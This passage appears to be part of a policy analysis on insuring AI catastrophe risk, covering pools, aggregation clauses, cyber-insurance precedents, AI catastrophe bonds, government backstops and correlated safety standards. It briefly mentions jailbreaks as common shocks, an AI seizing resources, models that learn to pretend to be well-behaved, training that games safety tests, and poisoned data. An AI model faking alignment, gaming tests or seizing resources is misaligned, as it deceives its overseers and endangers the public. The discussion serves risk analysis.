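A pool can even out the differences between its members' losses, but the part that hits every member has to fall on someone outside the pool or on the victims. Anthropic doubts that insurers could cover all of it. The warning to investors that Nolan quotes comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the company also says its current policies may not be sufficient.

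Prospectuses tend to describe risks pessimistically, partly because companies don't want shareholders to complain later that they weren't warned. Reinsurers, investors and governments also have far more money than the developers. But before taking on common shocks, any of them would want a contract that defines them.

### Splitting the losses by cause

Such a contract needs an aggregation clause that defines what counts as one event. A per-event limit caps what the payer owes for each event, and an annual limit caps the total for the year. An exclusion removes a cause so that a different contract can cover it, while layers divide losses by size.

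In the earlier example, each of the five firms has $4 billion and a 1% yearly chance of a $20 billion loss, with half of that chance coming from a common shock. Their pool covers only firm-specific losses. An outside carrier covers losses from any cause that leads to claims against two or more members.

| What happens in one year | Pool pays | Outside carrier pays | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|
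| One firm owes $20 billion because of its own security lapse | $20 billion | $0 | $0 |
| All five owe $20 billion each because of one jailbreak | $0 | $100 billion | $0 |
| Two firms owe $20 billion each, from separate causes | $20 billion | $0 | $20 billion |
| Two firms owe $20 billion each, from the same cause | $0 | $40 billion | $0 |

With the split, the pool would run out of money only about once in 4,000 years, compared with once in 190 years if it had to cover both kinds of loss. The pool and the carrier would each pay about $500 million a year on average, but the pool's bill could never exceed $20 billion, while the carrier's could reach $100 billion.

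### Why the parties would argue about cause

The damage is identical in the last two rows of the table, but the carrier pays nothing in one and $40 billion in the other. Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak in March. One criminal group uses it on the first firm's model in April, and another group adapts it for the second firm's model in June. The pool would say the jailbreak caused both disasters. The carrier would say that two groups committed two crimes, and that the second firm had two months to fix the problem and did not.

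Most of the evidence would be in the developers' own records, and the developers would want the carrier to pay. Trout and colleagues see a similar problem with policies that exclude failures of upstream models (the models a customer's product relies on). Insurers cannot enforce such an exclusion unless the customer keeps logs that show what failed. It would be even harder to classify a dangerous tendency that two developers' models acquired through similar training, because researchers might disagree about where it came from.

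A limit per event can reverse everyone's position on how many events occurred. If the carrier pays at most $50 billion per event, it would pay $50 billion for five $20 billion claims from one jailbreak. It would pay $90 billion if three of the claims came from one jailbreak and two from another, so the developers would now argue for two events.

Insurers fought over whether the attacks of September 11, 2001, were one event or two. Larry Silverstein, who had just leased the World Trade Center, had about $3.5 billion of property cover per event, and he argued that two planes meant two events. In 2004 one jury found one event and another found two, because different insurers had agreed to different wording.

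Reinsurance contracts for hurricanes reduce arguments over what counts as one event with an "hours clause", which typically groups all the damage within 72 hours. That works because a storm passes quickly and everyone knows when it arrived, but people might go on using a jailbreak for months.

A simpler contract would divide losses by their yearly total, whatever their cause. The pool could pay the first $20 billion of its members' claims in any year, and the carrier could pay the rest. In the five-firm example, about 99% of the carrier's expected payments would still come from the common shock, because two firms very rarely fail separately in the same year. The threshold would therefore separate the two kinds of loss almost as well as a definition of cause would.

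However, the members' own money would be spent first, so a common shock would still ruin all five. That may be useful, since it gives them a reason to prevent one. Once claims passed $20 billion, the members would be settling lawsuits with the carrier's money, so the carrier would insist on approving the settlements.

### What insurers cover now

Most insurers have not yet said whether their policies cover AI losses. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes a study published in September 2026 by the research organisation RAND, for which Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson read the policy terms that insurers had filed with US state regulators. Some insurers exclude AI losses and some cover them explicitly, but the largest group does neither. RAND identified this silent group by elimination, so its size is uncertain. Romanosky and Robinson warn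 that silent policies may still cover AI losses but make disputes more likely.

Policies that explicitly cover AI losses are small. Munich Re insures against models that perform badly, invent facts or discriminate, and AXA XL covers firms against poisoned training data. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, specialist policies are limited to $25 million to $50 million per customer. It would take 400 of the largest policies to pay for one $20 billion loss.

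Exclusions are spreading faster. More than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt them, and CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests by April 2026. RAND says it has no data on how many insurers use the standard exclusions that became available in January. The broadest wording, from W. R. Berkley, applies to any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover because of an accusation. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

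Insurers are especially wary of failures in upstream models. CSIS notes that most specialist AI policies do not cover businesses that use another company's foundation model, as most small businesses using AI do. In *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, Bolivar reports a reinsurance broker's warning that losses from one flawed model would not be geographically limited, as losses from a natural disaster are. Hinton reports RAND's list of ways in which AI losses could accumulate, which largely overlaps with that of Trout and colleagues. Both lists include dependence on common models and sudden changes in the law.

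RAND's review of lawsuits suggests that a legal change may be the most immediate of these dangers. Of 249 lawsuits over generative AI, 150 were about intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. Many developers trained their models in similar ways, so one ruling could affect several of them. By contrast, 84% of the public incidents RAND examined involved misinformation or deepfakes, which have led to far fewer lawsuits.

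Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that the worry about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, and they are probably right about everyday AI losses. They point out that existing policies already cover some AI liability without naming it, and that cyber insurance also began with tiny amounts of explicit cover before it grew into a $16.6 billion business in the United States. But cyber insurers achieved that growth partly by refusing to cover the worst shocks that hit many policyholders at once.

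### How cyber insurers limited common shocks

In 2017, a single piece of malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, causing damage that the White House put at $10 billion. Merck, an American drug company, claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers. They refused to pay because the policies excluded acts of war and the US government had blamed the Russian military for the attack.

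New Jersey's courts sided with Merck, and CSIS notes that the case settled in January 2024, a day before the state's supreme court was due to hear it. The parties had argued for more than six years over who should pay for a single event, even though nobody disputed that NotPetya had caused the damage.

Insurers responded by rewriting their policies. From 2019, Lloyd's of London made its members state whether each policy covered cyber losses. From March 2023, it required specialist cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Many cyber policies also exclude failures of the power grid or the internet. If a government used several developers' models in a devastating attack, similar exclusions could leave all of those developers without cover at the same time.

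The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 tested the remaining insurance coverage. It was caused by the security company's faulty update, which was an accident, so war exclusions did not apply. Parametrix, a company that models outages, estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft about $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of this. Many policies had low limits and paid for lost business only after a waiting period of several hours. Insurers came through this large common shock comfortably because their customers bore most of the losses.

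CrowdStrike's own liability is a closer comparison for an AI developer. Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million, but CrowdStrike argued that their contract capped its liability at less than $10 million. Such caps can stop customers from passing on all their losses to a developer after a common failure. They don't limit claims by people who have signed no contract, such as the patients of a hospital that an AI agent shuts down. Developers also give up some of this protection. According to Sellers, Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit.

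Cyber insurers have also sold a little of their risk to investors. In late 2023, four insurers and reinsurers issued the first publicly traded catastrophe bonds for cyberattacks and outages, worth about $400 million in total. Insurers' losses from the CrowdStrike outage were too small to reach the bonds' thresholds, so none paid out. The bonds show that investors will take on the risk of a digital common shock at some price, but the amounts so far would cover very little of the losses from an AI catastrophe.

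### Why outsiders can diversify what developers cannot

A common shock is undiversifiable for developers because it hits them all. For a company that also insures Florida against hurricanes and Japan against earthquakes, it is one more unrelated risk. Let σ_R be the standard deviation of a reinsurer's yearly losses, σ_A that of its share of the AI risk, and ρ the correlation between the two. After it takes on the AI risk, its standard deviation is

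√(σ_R² + σ_A² + 2ρσ_Rσ_A)

Suppose a reinsurer's losses have a standard deviation of $5 billion, and it takes on $1 billion of the $100 billion common shock. The standard deviation of that share is about $71 million. If the share is independent of the reinsurer's other losses, it raises the total standard deviation by only $0.5 million. With a correlation of 0.1, the increase is $7.5 million, still only about a tenth of the $71 million that a firm with no other risks would face.

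Reinsurers also seem to have enough money. The broker Aon put their total capital at more than $700 billion in 2025, so a $100 billion shock would use up about a seventh of it. But that capital also has to back their promises to cover hurricanes, earthquakes and lawsuits, and they are careful not to stake too much on any one cause.

The correlation may also be well above zero in a large AI disaster, the case that matters most, because reinsurers invest their premiums and AI companies make up a large part of the stock market. Trout and colleagues estimate that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years if insurers and investors withdrew. They also report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that do not mention AI, so reinsurers may already hold more of this risk than they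 realise.

### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Bond investors could add money that does not already back other insurance. In January 2026 Reti and Weil proposed AI catastrophe bonds in AI Frontiers. A developer would set up a separate legal entity to hold investors' money in safe assets as collateral, and would pay the investors a yearly sum, much like an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe occurred, some or all of the collateral would go towards the damages, whereas retrospective premiums would have to be collected after the loss.

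Reti and Weil consider three triggers for the payout.

| Trigger | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Accurate | Victims and investors may wait years |
| A measurable event occurs, such as an AI system seizing more than a set amount of resources | Fast | The event may not match the harm |
| AI losses across the whole industry pass a set total | No need to decide which company was at fault | Each developer has less reason to be careful |

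They think the best early design may combine triggers, for example by moving the money into escrow when a technical failure occurs and releasing it once a court confirms liability. For common shocks, the industry-total trigger looks most suitable because it avoids arguments about cause. Tying the price to a safety index based on independent audits, as they suggest, could partly make up for the weaker incentive by charging safer developers less.

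The price starts from the expected loss, which is the share of their money that investors should expect to lose in an average year:

yearly payment = expected loss + (risk multiple × expected loss)

Reti and Weil guess at an expected loss of 2% and a risk multiple of 4 to 6, so the developer would pay 10% to 14% of the collateral each year. If five developers each paid $10 million, they could buy $350 million to $500 million of cover in total. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which would still cover at most a twentieth of the $100 billion shock.

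Covering the whole shock would be expensive, but a more basic obstacle is that the developers would gain little from it. The shock's expected loss is 0.5% a year, so the same formula gives a price of 2.5% to 3.5%, or $500 million to $700 million a year for each of the five firms. Investors usually demand higher multiples for very rare events, so the true price would probably be higher. A firm that can lose only $4 billion has an expected loss from the shock of $20 million a year, and it would not willingly pay 25 times that to protect other people.

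A large developer could perhaps afford these bonds. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, though it lost $80.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Reti and Weil suggest that regulators could require a minimum amount of cover as a condition of a developer's licence. Any large market for the bonds would probably depend on such a rule. Capacity would still be a problem, since the world's catastrophe bonds for all kinds of disaster totalled somewhat more than $50 billion in 2025.

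Investors would also know much less than the developers. Anyone can look up a century of hurricane records, but a developer knows about near misses that investors don't, and could sell bonds just before releasing a model that worried its staff. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also doubts whether insurers have the expertise to cover an AI catastrophe, and bond investors are unlikely to have more. Reti and Weil propose compulsory disclosure and the safety index, which would draw on organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. The index does not exist yet, and its designers would have to estimate how much a good safety score lowers the chance of an event that has never happened.

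They add that if nobody bought the bonds, it would be a sign that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might simply be unable to judge the danger and prefer to buy something else.

Catastrophe bonds usually appeal to investors partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. AI bonds lack this advantage. Reti and Weil accept that a disaster big enough to trigger a payout would probably also bring down AI shares, and suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks. That would work for an individual investor, but somebody has to take the other side of the bet, so the loss stays within the financial system.

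### Government backstops

A government can borrow or tax after a disaster, so it does not need to hold $100 billion in reserve. It can spread the cost over decades and across people who have nothing to do with AI. Most proposals therefore have it cover the top layer of losses. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers: compulsory private liability insurance for each frontier developer, an industry pool for recurring but non-catastrophic losses, and federal reinsurance for extreme events.

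His pool would cover recurring losses, whereas the mutual that Trout and colleagues describe would pay for catastrophes. Recurring losses are more numerous and probably less correlated, so a pool can diversify them better, but they are also the losses that rich developers least need help with.

CSIS proposes a federal backstop, modeled on Price-Anderson, above private insurance and a pool that developers would fund after a loss. It cites a sketch from Trout and colleagues with about $500 million of private cover and a pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. Congress would prepare the scheme now but introduce it in stages. The government would first set up a database of AI incidents and work out which losses businesses cannot insure, because a backstop designed without that information would be "authorized in the dark".

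The risk of waiting is that the catastrophe may come first. After September 11, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which held up construction projects and grounded airlines until governments stepped in. Congress took fourteen months to pass the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Drafting a law in advance would at least shorten the time without cover.

CSIS wants that law to define the type of model failure it covers, the size of loss that triggers it and the official who decides whether it applies. It bases this recommendation on the Merck case. Clear definitions do not guarantee that the official will act, however. The terrorism act leaves certification to the Treasury secretary, and in its first two decades no secretary certified an attack, not even the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013.

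Correlation also makes the middle layer less dependable than it looks. If the five firms together promise $20 billion and a common shock causes $100 billion of damage, the government expects to pay $80 billion. But if investors abandon the industry and the firms can raise only half of what they promised, another $10 billion is left uncovered. The law would need to specify whether the government pays that amount or the victims bear the loss.

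The main objection to a backstop is that it subsidises risk. A guarantee has a cost even in years when nobody uses it. In the five-firm example, if the government charges nothing to cover everything above $20 billion, taxpayers provide a subsidy worth about $400 million a year. CSIS argues that if the optimists are right about private insurance, its backstop would never pay out "and thus would cost nothing", but this counts only the money spent.

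Who benefits depends on the liability rules. The developers could never have paid the $80 billion, so the immediate beneficiaries are the victims, who would otherwise get nothing from that layer. The developers benefit if the law also caps their liability below what they could pay, or if customers and lenders scrutinize them less because the government backs the industry. In both cases, developers have less reason to be careful.

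Some evidence supports this worry. CSIS reports that Trout and colleagues regard the terrorism programme as a subsidy in practice and cite signs that it has encouraged risk-taking. The government charges insurers nothing in advance for that cover, although it can later recover some of its costs through surcharges on policies. Stetler cites flood reinsurance as one precedent, but the federal flood insurance programme long charged many homeowners too little. It still owed the Treasury more than $20 billion in 2025, even though Congress had cancelled $16 billion of its debt in 2017.

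A government that backs an insurance pool can charge for its guarantee, as the British government does with Pool Re, the terrorism insurer founded in 1993. A government backing an AI pool could do the same and charge more to developers whose models performed badly in safety tests, though officials would have to set the price with as little data as anyone else. They could also make developers repay part of what the government paid out after a disaster, if enough of the industry survived to do so.

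A national backstop is also poorly suited to a worldwide shock. The same flaw could harm people in dozens of countries, but Congress would be unlikely to promise American taxpayers' money to all of them. CSIS notes that China is building its own national reserve for AI risks with state-controlled insurers. Whether victims were compensated might therefore depend largely on where the harm occurred.

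## Would common safety standards make developers' failures more alike?

Whoever covers the losses, whether a mutual, reinsurers or a government, will probably want developers to meet a common safety standard in return. A mutual might also pay for shared safety research. Both should make each developer safer. But if all developers adopt the same safeguard, they are all exposed to whatever it misses, much as pipes cracked in several French reactors because the reactors shared a pipe layout.

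Bank regulators have a similar problem. Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011) describes a model by Nicholas Beale, David Rand and Martin Nowak in which making individual banks safer can make the whole financial system more dangerous. Whether a common safety standard would have the same effect among AI developers depends on which risks it removes.

### Safer firms, weaker pool

In the earlier example, each of the five firms has a 1% yearly chance of a $20 billion catastrophe and $4 billion to pay for it. Half of each firm's risk comes from a common shock. Suppose a standard halves each firm's risk, but nine tenths of the remaining risk comes from the common shock.

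| | Before the standard | After the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's yearly chance of a catastrophe | 1% | 0.5% |
| Share of that risk in common | 50% | 90% |
| Chance that all five fail | 0.5% | 0.45% |
| Fall in the variability of a member's cost from pooling | 23% | 4% |
| A pool member's yearly chance of ruin | 0.52% | 0.45% |
| Expected damages per year | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Expected damages that the pool cannot pay | $400 million | $360 million |

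The standard leaves everyone better off, but once it is in place, the pool adds almost no further protection. A firm that meets the standard and joins no pool has a 0.5% chance of ruin, slightly lower than that of a pool member without the standard.

The standard could also have made joint failure more likely. Write p for each firm's risk and s for the common share, with p′ and s′ for their values afterwards. The chance that all five fail is about sp, so it rises if

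s′ / s > p / p′

A standard makes joint failure more likely only if it raises the common share of risk by a larger factor than it cuts each firm's risk. If half the risk is common to begin with, that share can at most double, so a standard that halves each firm's risk cannot make joint failure more likely. If only a tenth is common, the standard in the table would raise the chance that all five firms fail from 0.1% to 0.45%. That standard raises the chance only when the starting share is below 45%. Nobody knows the true share for AI catastrophes.

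A standard can raise the common share of failures while reducing both common and firm-specific risk. In the table, the standard removes nine tenths of the firm-specific risk and one tenth of the common risk, so most of the remaining failures are common ones. Joint failures become more frequent only if the standard introduces a new common flaw or spreads an existing one to firms that did not have it.

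### Adding a safeguard or replacing one

Common safety standards are most likely to make developers' failures more alike when firms replace their own safeguards with the standard one. Suppose each firm's own safeguard misses 10% of attacks, the standard one misses 5%, and all these misses are independent.

| Safeguards in use | Chance that an attack works on a given firm | Chance that it works on all five |
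|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| The common one instead | 5% | 1 in 20 |
| Both | 0.5% | 1 in 2 million |

A standard that sets a minimum and leaves firms' own safeguards in place is much safer than one that replaces them, but the weaknesses of real safeguards overlap. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines seven ways of making models safe and seven conditions under which they might fail. The three cheapest methods, in which a model learns from people's ratings, another AI's ratings, or a weaker supervisor, were all vulnerable to the same five conditions. One of the five is a model that learns early in training to pretend to be well-behaved. A standard would naturally favour cheap methods that developers already use, so combining several of them might add less protection than it seems. Dung and Mai reached these judgments by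 argument rather than experiment, and they call the analysis exploratory.

Regulation may have reduced the variety of risk models that insurers use. The EU's Solvency II rules, which took effect in 2016, require insurers to use certified risk models. Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer (2021), in *A simulation of the insurance industry*, argue that the rules pushed insurers towards a few outside vendors. In a survey of insurers in Bermuda, the share relying on a single vendor's model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017, and the share using all three main vendors fell from 21% to zero. Bermuda is outside the EU and the trend began before 2016, so the rules may explain only part of it. In the paper's simulation, an industry that used fewer models had more defaults and lower profits. Reinsurance reduced these effects but did not remove them.

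### What a model of hiring says about safety

Firms can end up too alike even if nobody requires it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagined two employers each hiring one person from the same group of candidates. Each employer can have its own staff rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a common algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both employers the same list. They choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

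A simplified version shows how the better algorithm can do harm. Only one of three candidates is good. An employer's own staff rank the good candidate first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The algorithm's figures are 55%, 25% and 20%.

- If both employers use their own staff, the one that chooses first finds the good candidate half the time. When it fails, the other employer's separate ranking finds that candidate 65% of the time. One of them succeeds in 82.5% of cases.
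- If both use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on one list, and one of them succeeds in only 80% of cases.

Each employer nevertheless does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and both end up worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this can happen under two fairly general conditions. One is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list is on average better than the second. The other is that an employer choosing second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

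The damage in their own examples is small. With three candidates, it was about 4% of the total value of the people hired, and in a case with three employers, each one's average fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one common model of ranking errors, sharing the algorithm made no difference. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) later proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that in a broad class of such models, employers acting selfishly always achieve at least half of the best possible total. However, their proof requires each ranking to be more likely right than wrong about any two candidates. If the rankings are systematically wrong, the loss has no limit. A blind spot in a common safeguard is a systematic error, so the guarantee may not hold in the case that matters most to a pool.

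The main result does not carry over directly to safety. Employers using the same algorithm compete for the same person, so the one that chooses second gets only the algorithm's second choice, but developers do not compete for hazards. If a common safeguard halves each developer's risk, the expected number of failures also halves, however strongly they are correlated. Similarity then does harm only because simultaneous failures are harder to pay for and because no firm gets a warning from another's accident.

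A second opinion is still valuable when all the models have the same flaw, because only one developer needs to find it, provided it tells the others. If five developers use the same test and it misses the flaw 20% of the time, nobody finds the flaw in 20% of cases. Five independent tests that each miss it 30% of the time would all miss it in only 0.24% of cases. Weaker but more varied tests can therefore protect the group better.

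### Sharing reports and data

Sharing reports of accidents and near misses can reduce the risks that developers share. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and developers need stronger incentives to use them. If most catastrophes have causes that somebody already understands, a standard that spreads the known fixes would make both individual and joint failures less likely.

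Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) found in *Monoculture Robust Learning* that how far models that learn from the same data can avoid failing together depends on where their errors come from. If a dangerous situation is missing from the data, every model trained on it may mishandle that situation, and training more models does not help. If the situation makes up one in 10,000 cases, a set of m examples omits it with probability (1 − 1/10,000)^m.

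| Data available to five developers | Chance that a given developer has no example | Chance that none of the five has one |
|---|---|---|
| One common set of 10,000 | 37% | 37% |
| Five separate sets of 10,000 | 37% | 0.7% |
| One common set of 50,000 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Keeping each developer's data separate protects the group but leaves each developer as exposed as before. Combining all the data protects the group equally well and each developer far better, even though it makes the developers more alike. This is a strong argument for pooling incident reports, but it does not apply to data that an attacker has poisoned, because pooling would spread the poisoned data to every developer.

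Other errors come from chance in training, such as the random settings a model starts with. Training again on the same data can then help. Let q be the chance that one training run gets a particular input wrong, and let ρ here measure how often the answer would change if the developer collected new data but kept the same random settings. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a fraction of at least 1 − √ρ of possible datasets, the chance that k runs all get the input wrong is at most

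(2q + √ρ)^k

If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, all five runs fail together at most 0.03% of the time, for at least 90% of datasets. Methods this stable can need a lot of data, and Cohen and colleagues think that giving each model a separate part of the data is usually more practical. Each model then learns from less data, which developers competing on ability would probably reject. The proofs also concern simple yes-or-no classification, so they are only a rough guide to frontier models.

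For a pool, the most promising arrangement may be to share incident reports widely and let members build their own safeguards from them.

### Standards for results

A standard can preserve variety by specifying results and leaving the method open. Trout and colleagues compare this to testing how quickly a car stops instead of checking that it has brakes. For an AI agent, the standard would limit how many attacks in a test may succeed, and each company would decide how to stop them.

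*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to the thresholds at which developers must add protections. Developers' published thresholds differ substantially, which makes them hard to compare and could encourage a race to the bottom. The paper derives common minimum thresholds for cyber and biological misuse from the harm a model could be expected to cause. Two developers could use quite different safeguards to meet the same threshold.

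The test is the weak point because every developer has to pass the same one. If it misses a danger, developers have little reason to guard against it, and training may teach models to do well on the test without becoming safer. Using several testing organisations and changing the tests often would help. For well-understood problems, such as keeping a model off the internet during testing, prescribing the method still seems sensible.

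Common standards could also make developers' legal liabilities less correlated. Trout and colleagues argue that a widely accepted standard gives courts a stable idea of what reasonable care involves, so one ruling is less likely to suddenly change every developer's liability. But if a court found the standard inadequate, every developer that relied on it would face greater legal risk at the same time.

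### Could a pool pay its members to be different?

Left alone, a firm has little reason to avoid resembling its rivals. VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* points out that a bank ignores the extra danger it creates for others by becoming more like them. The prospect of a government rescue can make this worse. The Minneapolis Fed's *Too correlated to fail* describes banks that could spread their mortgages between Florida and New York but all choose Florida. If Florida does badly, every bank is in danger and the government has a strong incentive to rescue them. A backstop that paid only when several AI developers failed together could reward similarity in the same way.

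A mutual could use its prices to encourage members to adopt different safeguards. Suppose it pays $2 billion per claim and holds $10 billion, enough to pay all five members at once. If reserves cost an extra 5% a year, each member's share is $100 million, ten times the $10 million a year that each is expected to claim after the standard. If one member then adopts a safeguard that is equally reliable but fails at different times from the others, its expected claims stay the same, but the mutual needs only $8 billion. That saves $100 million a year, which the mutual could pass on as a discount. A mutual that relied on retrospective premiums would hold no such reserve, so it would have no saving to pass on.

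However, this discount could reward a dangerous member. If the unusual safeguard doubled that firm's risk to 1%, the expected damage to the public would rise by $100 million a year, but the mutual would pay only $10 million of that and would still save $100 million in reserve costs. Dung and Mai recommend giving priority to safety techniques whose failures are uncorrelated, often even over more reliable ones. That makes sense for layers of protection inside one company, where harm occurs only if every layer fails, but it is bad advice for choosing between companies, because each company's failure hurts people. A mutual should therefore require a minimum level of safety from every member before it offers discounts for unusual safeguards.

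It would also have to measure how differently models fail, since two safeguards with different designs may miss the same attacks. It could reasonably start with the measure Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use, the number of distinct attacks needed to break every member's model.

### What has been tried

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal tests on the other's public models, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). They used different tests and shared their findings, though the exercise involved only two companies.

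Other industries have shared information about incidents for longer than AI developers have. Trout and colleagues credit aviation's confidential reporting systems with large improvements in safety, but they doubt that AI developers would report near misses unless the law required it.

Businesses that build or use AI agents can get results-based certification. Of the four standards that Trout and colleagues compare, only AIUC-1 requires minimum scores in regular tests, and its tests and rules change every quarter. It also prescribes particular safeguards, so it is only partly results-based, and it does not cover the companies that supply the underlying models. Trout and colleagues disclose that Trout's employer maintains AIUC-1.

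Insurers routinely charge customers with good safeguards less, by up to about 40% in nuclear insurance and 25% in cyber insurance. The discounts reward safer customers, whether or not their safeguards are the same as everyone else's. Heinrich and colleagues suggest that regulators reward variety in insurers' risk models, but no insurer appears to have made variety a condition of AI cover.

Frontier developers' approaches to safety currently vary somewhat, without any deliberate effort to make them differ. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that the differences between developers' safety frameworks make standardisation harder but may show over time which approaches work best. Introducing a detailed common standard too early would end that comparison before anyone had learned much from it.
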